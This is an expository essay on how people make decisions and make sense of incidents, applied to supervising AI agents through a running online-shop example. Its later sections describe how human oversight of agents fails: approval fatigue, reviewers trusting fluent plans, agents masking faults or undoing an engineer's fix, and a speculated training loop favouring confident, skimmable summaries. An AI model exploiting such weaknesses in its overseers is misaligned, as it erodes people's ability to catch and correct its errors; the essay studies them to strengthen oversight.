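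Older theories treat deciding as a comparison of expected values. The decision-maker lists the options, estimates the probability and the gain or loss of each outcome, multiplies the two and adds up the results for each option. Say a restart has an 80 per cent chance of losing the shop one minute of sales and a 20 per cent chance of causing an overload that loses it 40 minutes. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8 minutes. If going back to the old version would lose six minutes for certain, the engineer should go back, by this method. But the answer depends heavily on the 20 per cent estimate, which is hard to make in a complex situation, and the engineer may not have time for the calculation.

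### One option at a time

Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people manage without such a comparison. Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021), in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, set out its steps for the US Army. (Their Klein is Devorah, not Gary.)

Experienced people first notice whether a situation feels familiar. If it does, four things come to mind together: the cues that matter, a sensible goal, an expectation of what will happen next and a typical action. For example, an engineer who recognises the payment service's memory crash watches the memory graph and ignores alerts from neighbouring services. Their goal is to get checkout working before looking for the faulty line of code. They immediately think of a restart and expect memory use to drop within a minute of it.

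The person acts right away when the match is good, but if something differs from earlier cases, they first imagine carrying out the action, which Klein calls mental simulation. The engineer pictures the restart, remembers that the service will reload everything from the database, and realizes this would go badly at the evening peak. Restarting one copy at a time might solve the problem. If no change makes the action workable, the engineer drops it and imagines the next one.

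If the situation is unfamiliar, or an expectation fails, the person has to gather more information and revise the frame (their current account of what is going on) before choosing an action. The person takes the first option that seems likely to work, without ever ranking the options. This is fast but can miss a better one.

### What the fire commanders reported

The model came from interviews with officers who command crews at fires. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' experience and all had at least 12. Each officer chose a difficult or unusual incident, usually a recent one, and told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it with a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, known and considered at each stage.

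The interviews covered 32 incidents with 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done more than one thing. The officers rarely saw these moments as decisions. When an officer couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves.

In 127 cases (81 per cent), the officers recognised the situation as typical and acted without considering a second option. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to save time by comparing only two options. The officers compared options in 18 cases and had to invent an option in the other 11. By the officers' estimates, they made 78 per cent of the decisions in under a minute, but these times exclude sizing up the fire, which may be the harder part.

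One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a sign at a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. He considered all three in less than a minute. The belt was made for a firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope. He had used mental simulation to rule out two bad options in seconds, but it had not shown him that the belt was too big.

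The study is good evidence that experienced officers often act without comparing options, but weaker evidence that they act well. The researchers studied how the officers decided and did not judge whether the decisions were right. The accounts also rely on memory, and nobody formally checked whether two researchers would classify the same decision alike. Klein and colleagues themselves offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses. Later researchers have found the same pattern in other fields, including military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

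### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman made his name by studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the successes of experts. They expected to disagree about intuition and found that they mostly didn't. Both accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. They conclude that it deserves trust under two conditions:

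- The environment has to offer regular cues, that is, stable links between what people can observe and what happens next, or between what they observe and what an action will lead to.
- The person needs enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A burning building very probably shows signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander can learn to notice them. A trader trying to predict the price of a single share has no such cues, because the price already reflects any helpful public information. Sometimes the cues exist but people have had no chance to learn them, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of a crew facing a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage.

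People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. In a less serious case, an engineer might let the agent add copies of a service every evening when pages slow down, then credit the copies when pages speed up, even though they sped up because customers had gone to bed.

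An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is right. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how consistent the information is, whatever its quality. Experts can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may judge a company's accounts well but miss signs of fraud. Professionals and the people watching them have trouble telling where the skill stops.

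### Little to learn from in complex situations

Causes and effects in complex situations may not repeat, so someone who has been through ten of them may have learned little about the eleventh. This is a problem for the argument that people should rely on experienced judgement when prediction fails, because the same irregularity that prevents prediction also keeps people from acquiring that judgement.

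Kahneman and Klein regard firefighting as an environment with fairly reliable cues, so the fire commanders are not a counterexample. A burning house may look chaotic to a bystander, but these officers had seen hundreds of house fires. One of them knew that if his hoses were reaching the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it stayed dark, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. In Cynefin's terms, most of the 156 decisions were probably clear or complicated for the people who made them.

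The problem is less severe when a situation is only partly irregular. Cues can be reliable even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where a good player learns to recognise favourable bets but still loses many of them. An engineer who has handled several overloads can't predict how the next one will end, but may have learned that it usually gets worse when services repeat their requests. Judgement of this kind deserves some trust during an outage, and much more than a feeling about how customers will respond to a new discount.

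Where cues are weak, a simple statistical rule may beat an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared the two. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, people in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Rules can pick up weak patterns and, unlike people, apply them the same way every time. But someone has to build the rule from many similar cases, and conditions must then stay much the same. Complex situations often lack both similar cases and stable conditions, so this research alone doesn't justify replacing the engineer with a formula.

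### Noticing that something is wrong

Defenders of experience can reply that experts recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and then decide differently. There is good support for the claim that they recognise it. One of the fire officers described leading his crew into a burning house and spraying what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed into the basement, where the real fire was. He credited a "sixth sense", while the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the usual pattern.

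Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice anomalies as a mark of genuine expertise. Experts notice an anomaly by comparing events with a pattern they have learned, so they still need a regular background for the odd event to stand out. Kahneman and Klein also explain that experts with this ability can still have unreliable confidence in their intuitions, because judging an intuition requires knowing where it came from, and people generally don't.

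Experts do decide differently in unfamiliar situations, but that is less reassuring. One fire in the study was far outside the officers' experience. An oil tank had ruptured at a pumping station in midwinter, and the flames rose more than 50 feet. The site had no water and very little foam. The researchers counted the fire as three incidents, and the officers departed from their usual way of deciding much more often there than in the other incidents.

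| How officers decided | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Invented an option | 4 | 7 |
| Total decisions | 22 | 134 |

The chiefs knew that the fire was beyond their experience. "Our heads were like stone," one said. They struggled for two days, set aside the third day for planning, and took a week to contain the fire. They succeeded largely because they called in consultants who had fought fires of this size and saw immediately what to do. Recognising that the situation was unfamiliar helped the chiefs mainly because it led them to seek help from people who found it familiar, and in a truly complex situation such people may not exist.

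These interviews also cannot show how often experts miss an anomaly, or how often they pull a crew out of a house that would not have collapsed. The ability could still be useful in oversight, because a supervisor who senses that something is off can pause the agent without knowing why, as long as pausing is safe. Pausing also takes less skill than choosing a good probe.

### Reviewing a colleague's code

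*Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) covers work closer to the engineer's own. In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change and decides whether to accept it. The researchers followed 10 developers at a multinational software company through 34 reviews. One researcher sat beside them and asked them to think aloud. The reviews took 19 minutes on average and ranged from one minute to 75.

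The researchers divided the transcripts into 1,159 passages and identified the question the developer was trying to answer in each. Reviews began with an orientation phase, in which the developers chose a change, found out who had written it and asked what it was for. They then repeatedly read the code, judged it and decided what to look at next. This second phase accounted for 73 per cent of the passages.

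Gullstrand Heander and colleagues map both phases onto Klein's model. Orientation gives the reviewer expectations, and when code violates them, the reviewer comments, asks a question or looks for more information. Reviewers also mentally simulate what would happen if the change went live, and they rely on what they know about the code's author. One reviewer saw that a change came from a colleague who had long been in charge of the testing framework, and concluded that it would probably include tests.

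The mapping would explain an earlier finding that developers can need up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace. They can already read code, but they still have to learn what normally goes wrong there and what each colleague tends to do. However, the fit with Klein's model is the researchers' interpretation of what people said at one department, and they didn't check whether the reviewers' decisions were right. They also observed only reviews of colleagues' work, not of code submitted by agents.

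### Learning to read an agent

To judge an agent's request, the engineer needs to know both the shop and the agent. The engineer can build up knowledge of the shop over years, but what they know about the agent may become outdated when its maker releases a new model, which now happens every few months. If a reviewer needs up to a year to learn the habits of a new workplace, a supervisor may never get to know an agent whose habits keep changing.

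The fire commanders had decades of practice. AI agents were so new in 2025 that Dhanorkar and colleagues chose not to ask the developers they recruited how long each had used them. Developers may also find it hard to apply their colleagues' experience, because their setups vary. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and found 13 different combinations of agents and add-ons.

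Feedback is also scarce. Suppose the engineer judges ten requests each working day, and one in a hundred would do harm. In three months, or about 60 working days, the engineer judges 600 requests, six of them harmful. If half of those six are discovered only after the next model arrives, the engineer has three examples to learn from while the lesson still applies.

Some regular cues do seem to exist. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had a sense of what the agent nearly always got right and what it tended to get wrong. Others became suspicious when a run took unusually long, and one had noticed that agents start doing random things after half an hour or an hour. The agent's own account of its reasoning was a worse guide, because it could sound just as confident when it was wrong. Many developers also treated a good plan as a sign of good work, which holds only if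 the agent follows the plan. The interviews didn't test how well any of these signs predict failure.

How quickly supervisors learn probably depends on the type of mistake. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Dhanorkar and colleagues found less monitoring, perhaps because the developers they interviewed gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The survey's most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), or changed more than the developer asked for (51 per cent). Supervisors can often see such mistakes within minutes, so practice should help.

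Experience may teach developers less about mistakes that look like good work. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users. Their most common worry, named by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. A developer who approves code with such a bug gets no signal at the time and may never connect the eventual failure with that approval. The shop's engineer may therefore become good at spotting an agent that edits files unrelated to its task, but learn little about harmless-looking settings that cause trouble in the Christmas rush. The engineer may still feel equally confident judging both, because the agent writes a tidy explanation for each request.

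Supervising can also weaken the expertise it depends on. Fire officers had all fought fires before they gradually took on command. Developers who delegate their coding get less hands-on practice, and 12 of the 21 users in the *Hedwig* survey worried about losing their understanding of the code. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even a very small change, such as to a font size, had taken quite a while because an agent had written the code.

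Developers have found ways to rely less on judgement in the moment. Park and colleagues applied their findings to discussions on Reddit and found that developers put more effort into planning, hand some of the supervision to other agents, and turn guidance they keep repeating into reusable instructions. These instructions preserve what a developer has learned, and some may still work with the next model. But they also set oversight in advance, so experienced supervisors of agents are partly moving back towards the method that, according to the argument, should be replaced.

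A company could also give its engineers better practice. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing an infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they couldn't say how. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers identified the cues by going through specific cases with the nurses. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff. Similarly, the company could replay recorded incidents, pause each one when the agent requests approval, ask the engineer to decide, and then show what happened. The engineer would get feedback within minutes instead of weeks, though the company would need new recordings whenever a new model changed how the agent behaves.

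## Sensemaking and the supervisor's picture of events

An engineer who pauses an agent because something feels wrong still has to work out what is wrong. Sensemaking means building and revising an account of events. It usually starts with a surprise like this one, or with alerts that continue after a restart should have stopped them.

Situation awareness is what a person has noticed and understood at a given moment. An engineer who knows at 20:05 which services are failing, and roughly what they will do next, has good situation awareness. Sensemaking is how the engineer gets that knowledge and corrects it when it turns out to be wrong. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) therefore calls sensemaking a process and not a state.

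Decision-making is choosing what to do. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, the organisation researcher Karl Weick (1993) contrasts the clear questions of decision-making with the vague ones of sensemaking. Whether to restart the cart service is a clear question, but it only arises once the engineer has some answer to the vague question of what kind of trouble the shop is in. Comes (2026) points out in *Sensemaking AI* that in practice people go back and forth between the two, because a new understanding of the situation also changes what they want to achieve.

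### The Mann Gulch fire

Weick developed his account by studying a fire that killed 13 men in Mann Gulch, Montana. On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, joined a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. Their radio was smashed on landing. The spotters on the plane expected what crews called a 10:00 fire, one the crew would have under control by ten the next morning.

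The men ate supper and set off at about ten past five. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with the ranger and began to worry that the thick forest nearby was a death trap. He had his deputy lead the crew across the gulch and down towards the river while he and the ranger ate a quick meal. Dodge took the lead again at 5:40, then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead and was coming towards them. He turned the men uphill through tall grass. Soon 30-foot flames were moving behind them at about seven miles an hour. Dodge told the men to drop their tools. Then he set light to the grass ahead and called on everyone to lie in the ashes, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn, but nobody obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a crevice in the ridge. The official time of the deaths is 5:56.

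In Weick's account, the crew kept believing they faced a 10:00 fire, one they could contain by 10:00 the next morning, until it was too late. The flames looked fierce, but Dodge, the foreman, had stopped to eat and one of the men was taking photographs, so the crew assumed the fire wasn't serious. Only Dodge had seen it jump the gulch, and the others did not know why he turned them away from the river. When he lit a second fire that could have saved them, it seemed to block their only way out.

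Part of this is what Weick calls enactment, in which people's actions become part of the situation they then have to understand. Dodge meant nothing by eating supper, but his crew took it as a sign of how dangerous the fire was. His escape fire solved one problem but created another for the men. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) returned to the idea in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, about the deaths of 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. They argued that researchers had mostly studied what happens after enactment. An agent's repairs likewise change the situation the engineer has to understand. Every restart sets off new alerts and leaves a gap in the measurements, so the engineer has to separate the effects of the fault from the effects of the repairs.

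Weick also thinks the crew stopped working as a group. The deputy normally walked at the back and repeated orders, so once he moved to the front, nobody checked that the men had understood them. Weick argues that the group broke up first and that panic followed. He notes in support that Sallee and Rumsey stayed together and that Dodge never stopped thinking about his crew.

The evidence for all this is thin. Weick relied on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean began collecting documents only in 1976, long after Dodge had died. Maclean took Sallee and Rumsey back to the gulch and found that they remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than the minutes after. Weick reconstructed what the dead men thought. Sallee and Rumsey ignored the escape fire like everyone else, so they may have survived because of the crevice and not because they had each other's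 company. The deafening noise could by itself explain why an order had no effect. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post, raises the question of whether Weick got the facts right, given how much theory and management advice relies on them. Mann Gulch is best read as an illustration of how a sound order can make no sense to the people who hear it.

### Fitting data to a frame

Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* describes how a person forms and corrects an account of events. It defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The data are the signals a person picks up, and the frame is the account that connects them, such as a story or a map. People begin with one or two striking facts, called anchors, which bring a frame to mind. The frame then guides which other facts they look for, which ones they dismiss as noise and what they think the rest mean.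 Sieck and colleagues found that even experts rarely carry a complete model of a complex system in their heads and instead put one together from fragments of cause and effect when they need it.

Sieck and colleagues distinguish six sensemaking activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing it with others, seeking a new one, and reframing. People don't do these in a fixed order, and all six could happen during one bad evening at the online shop.

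A harmless new version of the payment service goes live in the morning. At 19:30 somebody starts a sales report that reads three years of orders from the database. Payments now have to wait for the database, and the service keeps every waiting payment in memory. At 19:40 the server agent reports that the service has run short of memory and that the agent has restarted it. The engineer's anchors are the memory shortage and the new version, and they suggest a familiar but wrong frame, in which the new version leaks memory, meaning that it keeps claiming memory and never gives it back.

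The engineer *elaborates* the frame by looking for signs of a leak. Memory use climbs, drops at each restart and climbs again, as expected. But a restart also throws away the waiting payments, so the graph would look the same whether the cause was a leak or a buildup of payments. At 19:55 the engineer approves a return to the old version.

Ten minutes later there is reason to question the frame. Memory is climbing again, although the old version had run for weeks without trouble. The product pages are also slow, and they don't use the payment service.

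The engineer *preserves* the frame instead, reasoning that some copies of the service must still be running the new version and that product pages are always slower in the evening. Sieck and colleagues call such arguments knowledge shields. Each one is reasonable, and people are often right to keep a frame when a single reading looks odd, because the reading may be wrong. Keeping the frame becomes a problem when the excuses accumulate. The engineer lets the agent continue its restarts, which slow the database further.

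At 20:20 a colleague asks how things would look if the database were the problem. The engineer can now *compare* two frames by looking for evidence that distinguishes them. A queue would mean many waiting payments, while a leak would continue even with few. The monitoring page shows 4,000 waiting payments, when 20 is normal. If neither frame had fitted, the engineer would have had to *seek* another, perhaps by listing everything that changed shortly before 19:40.

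*Reframing* gives the old facts new meanings. The engineer had attributed the slow product pages to the time of day, but now sees them as evidence of a database problem. The goal also changes, from repairing the payment service to reducing the load on the database. The engineer stops the sales report, and the queue empties.

The agent's first message had already called the problem a memory shortage, so the engineer started from that diagnosis. When a supervisor and an agent share the same wrong picture of events, human approval adds little protection. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine does what would be right in the world its model describes, but cannot tell when the real world is different.

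Sieck and colleagues used a real case from Kosovo to test how people question a frame. US troops had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. As the troops withdrew their armoured vehicles, the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. Participants read about this and said what they would want to know. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped riding, and half questioned whether the students were making the decision themselves. Among people with training but no field experience, 4 per cent asked the first question and 9 per cent asked the second. The students' mothers wouldn't let them ride. Only three participants suspected that the families were behind the drop, and field experience made no difference.

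Experience therefore helped people ask better questions but did not help them guess better. In a second scenario, about an Afghan governor whose loyalties were unclear, the evidence was contradictory, but experienced officers also began with more confidence in their understanding than laypeople (71 against 53 per cent).

The question people set out to answer still matters. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, people used a simulated laboratory to work out how genes control one another. Those who kept looking for support for their first hypothesis never succeeded, while those who tried to explain the unexpected results tended to find the answer. An engineer in the same position should focus on explaining the failed return to the old version.

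The evidence for the data-frame model is weaker than these experiments. Klein's group refined the model by sorting accounts of incidents, many from its own earlier studies, including the one of fire officers. The model provides names for what people do with a frame, but it doesn't predict when they will defend a bad one.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the ironies of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening. Yet they still have to take over when the machine fails, and those cases tend to be the hardest. In a later article that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that have since led to accidents.

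Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some steps in their argument are much better supported than others.

Researchers have observed that people take shortcuts when they judge AI output, such as mistaking a fluent style or citations for accuracy. Early evidence also suggests that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions while writing, but this doesn't show that they would catch fewer errors when overseeing an AI system.

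The claim that supervising agents erodes skill over the years is an inference from other kinds of automation, supported by developers' own reports that they find it hard to stay engaged. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that tested the same supervisors before and after months of overseeing agents. Their argument may be stronger for beginners, who have no earlier skill to lose. Someone who hands a task to an agent before learning to do it may never acquire the knowledge that oversight requires.

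The most speculative step is a feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives users results to judge, while an agent takes actions that users must authorise in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Neither side has much data. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than beginners do, which fits adaptation better than decline but is only indirect evidence.

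### Approval fatigue

Attention can fail within an afternoon, long before any skill fades. People who have to answer one approval request after another stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

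In 31 reports, some of which also belong to the first group, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits any code the file contains. A well-rested reviewer could easily make the same mistake, so fatigue is only part of the problem.

All 290 reports describe something that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands comes closer to measuring a failure rate, but it doesn't separate reviewers who approved a command because they were tired from those who would have approved it in their first minute of reviewing.

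*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had fallen. It suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that this strain leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand. But supervision may instead feel demanding because the developer has lost track of the code.

Requiring approval for more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, using real scored data on agents' actions but no human reviewers. As an invented example, suppose the server agent proposes 100 changes a day, 4 of them harmful, and an automatic check picks out 20 that include 3 of the harmful ones. An engineer who reviews only those 20 and catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones among them stops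 2.4 a day on average. An engineer who reviews all 100 and catches 40 per cent stops 1.6. Reviewing everything would be better only if the engineer caught more than 60 per cent. No study has measured how much the catch rate falls as people who supervise agents review more actions, so a company would have to measure this for its own engineers.

### Eighteen aviation incidents

Even an alert supervisor can lose track of events because of how the machines behave. Some of the best evidence comes from aviation, where crews have long supervised several automatic systems at once. Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 incidents and accidents in a 2025 study that Woods summarises. They focused on the automation in each case and traced how mismatches developed between the crew, the machines and the actual situation, and how people resolved them.

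They found that one automatic system can hide the misbehaviour of another. A system may also compensate for a fault until the aircraft reaches an unusual state that is harder to recover from. The shop's agent could do this by adding a copy of the payment service whenever the service slows down. Neither the customers nor the engineer would notice anything until the shop ran out of machines.

Automation can also counteract or overrule a crew trying to fix the problem. At the shop, the engineer might stop the sales report to relieve the database, and a second agent assigned to restart failed tasks might then start it again.

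When automation goes wrong, it can also speed events up, sometimes in a phase of flight when the crew already has little time to diagnose the problem. Safeguards can add to the difficulty. A missed alarm delays the diagnosis, a false one can prompt the wrong action, and too many alerts at once can make the important one hard to notice. Crews could be unsure which system controlled what, and the systems sometimes returned control to them late and abruptly.

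The crews were also central to resolving these problems, mostly by reconfiguring the automation. To do the same, an engineer must know which agents are running, what each may change and how to switch one off without disturbing the others. This gets harder when companies use agents to supervise other agents. Rayo and colleagues warn that people who monitor automation that itself monitors automation need new ways to see what is happening.

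These findings come from 18 selected cases, so they show what can happen but not how often. Most aircraft automation also follows fixed logic, so crews can learn in training how it behaves. An agent's behavior is less stable, though the engineer can at least ask it what it has done and check the answer against the trace.

### Help that misleads

Experiments with other AI systems give reason to doubt that better explanations from the agent would remedy the problem. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested three AI tools meant to help nurses recognise patients who are about to have an emergency. The tools gave different combinations of recommendations and explanations. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part in the study, which used ten historical patient cases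 (TDAI, *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2025).

AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent, but that performance fell sharply when the prediction was wrong. A company that tested its engineers and its agent only on routine faults would therefore see the benefit of accurate predictions but not the harm from wrong ones. Woods reports that explanations did not improve the joint performance of person and machine. Nearly all the study's participants were students, however, and they were judging patients with the help of a prediction, not supervising a system that acts.

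Explanations can make wrong advice more harmful. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study by Ghassemi, Xu, Daneshjou and others in which people diagnosed skin conditions from images. DHInsights reports that for laypeople, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy by 13.4 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 per cent when it was wrong. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when given a prediction without an explanation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

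An older pair of experiments, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), is closer to the engineer's job. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes. In the first experiment, they had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding an ambiguous piece of information made them more complacent again and worsened their performance. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference. An explanation may therefore help most when supervisors have little other information, which is also when they are least able to check it.

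### Designs that support sensemaking

Sieck and colleagues warned that software can't give a person an understanding of events, because people interpret data through their own frames no matter how well a tool condenses it. But designers can make it easier to notice when a frame is failing.

One simple approach is to have supervisors write down their own view before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues list this among many proposals, and the study of skin conditions gives it some support. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment. In the shop, the engineer would look at the graphs and type a one-line guess before opening the agent's diagnosis. This takes time during an outage, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users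 may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on the data-frame model. Its system lists the premises behind a pending action and marks each as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A consequential action can go ahead only when every premise it depends on is committed, unless the expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk. In the paper's example, a physics pupil scores 85 per cent in drills on Newton's third law but can't explain it. The premise that good drill scores show understanding becomes contested, and the system proposes that the pupil explain the law in his own words before the teacher moves on.

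During the shop's bad evening, the premise that the new version leaks memory would have become contested at 20:05, when the old version showed the same climb in memory use. The system would then have blocked further restarts until the engineer checked the number of waiting payments or overrode the block. This would make it harder to preserve a frame with one excuse after another. But the design works only for premises that somebody has written down, and a tired engineer can override a block as easily as approve a request. Jain and colleagues predict that the design would lead to quicker commitments of equal quality and fewer misplaced approvals, but they haven't yet tested it.

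Woods's "What's Next" diagrams show supervisors what each automatic system is about to do, alongside other events. With such a diagram, the engineer might have seen the next three restarts before they reached the database. So far the diagrams exist only as custom examples, and there are no tools to produce them for large systems.

Other proposals change how the work is organised rather than the interface. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that reveal whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Because these measures don't depend on how alert the supervisor feels, they can still work when the supervisor's judgement is failing. However, planted errors and records of how long each review takes are also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to appear thorough without checking carefully.

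Comes reviewed 101 articles on human-centred AI and argues that the field mostly ignores time pressure, high stakes and shifting teams, which are the conditions of an outage. The method used in the nurses' experiments could fill that gap. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* calls it Joint Activity Testing, which means measuring people and machines together. A company that already replays recorded incidents for training could turn them into such a test. It would include incidents where the agent's diagnosis is badly wrong, have half of the engineers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and compare how long each group keeps the wrong frame.

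## Probes: small actions taken in order to learn

On the shop's bad evening, the engineer could settle whether there was a memory leak by looking up the number of waiting payments. In a complex situation, there may be nothing to look up, because the system has never faced the change the engineer is considering. The engineer can then create evidence with a probe, a small action taken mainly to learn. Probing lets people find out what they couldn't predict, while keeping the harm tolerable if they turn out to be wrong.

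A probe differs from a test or a pilot. A test compares something with a known standard. For example, the engineer runs a test when she replays the memory crash in a copy of the shop to see whether the agent restarts the right service, because she already knows the right answer. A pilot is a first small run of a plan that an organisation hopes to adopt, so its organisers want it to succeed, whereas a probe can be just as informative if it fails.

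A probe can be a controlled experiment, which measures the effect of one change by comparing cases that are otherwise alike. If customers are randomly chosen to get the old version of the payment service, the remaining customers provide the comparison. But an engineer who stops the cart service from repeating its requests has only one shop, with no other to compare it with, and must judge the effect by watching the queues.

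Trial and error means trying full-size solutions one after another, often without deciding beforehand how much loss to accept from each attempt or what would count as failure. An example is restarting every service in turn until the pages load.

### Probing the agent, the shop or both

A supervisor can probe the agent. For example, the engineer might add a harmless false alert to a copy of the shop and watch how the agent responds. The engineer would learn something about the agent's habits, but nothing about how real customers behave.

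An agent can also probe the shop under supervision. The engineer sets the limits, and the agent chooses a change, makes it and reads the queues. The result shows how the shop responds, provided the agent reports it correctly.

Finally, the company can release the agent and its actions together on a small scale, perhaps by letting it handle one customer in a hundred. This is the most realistic arrangement, but the results are harder to interpret. If sales fall, the agent may have chosen badly, or customers may have reacted in a way nobody could have predicted.

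Success in one of these arrangements is weak evidence of success in the others. An agent that ignores every false alert in the copy may still overload the live database, and one that repairs databases well may still believe a customer's lies.

### Designing a probe

Snowden and Boone recommend experiments that are "safe to fail" but say little about how to set one up. Snowden and Rancati (2021) give the fullest advice in a field guide to managing complexity and chaos in crises, written during the COVID-19 pandemic and published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They tell decision-makers to map their situation and then ask what they can change, which of those changes they can monitor, and where they could quickly amplify a success or limit a failure.

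Each question shortens the list. During an overload, the engineer could change how often services repeat requests, take down the discount banner, or email customers to ask them to come back later. The last question rules out the email because nobody can unsend it.

The guide recommends running several experiments in parallel, even some with contradictory aims, because nobody knows which will work. The engineer might stop the cart service from repeating requests, make the search service wait longer before repeating its own, and hide the banner from some customers. Trying these one at a time would take longer and could tempt the engineer to settle on the first that seemed to help. However, all three affect the same database, so their effects may mix. Starting the experiments a few minutes apart would make their effects easier to distinguish.

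Each probe needs a limit on harm, such as a maximum number of customers, minutes or pounds. Snowden and Boone call such limits barriers. Their example is eBay, whose founders set a few simple rules, such as paying on time and describing goods honestly, and let people trade freely within them. The server agent's permissions and its cap on changes are barriers of the same kind. Safe probing therefore needs some oversight fixed in advance and cannot simply replace it.

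The engineer should also write down beforehand what would count as success or failure. The probe might succeed if the queue halves within five minutes, and fail if more than 2 per cent of the payments in it go wrong. Without criteria set in advance, the engineer can explain away almost any result, as people do when they defend a failing frame.

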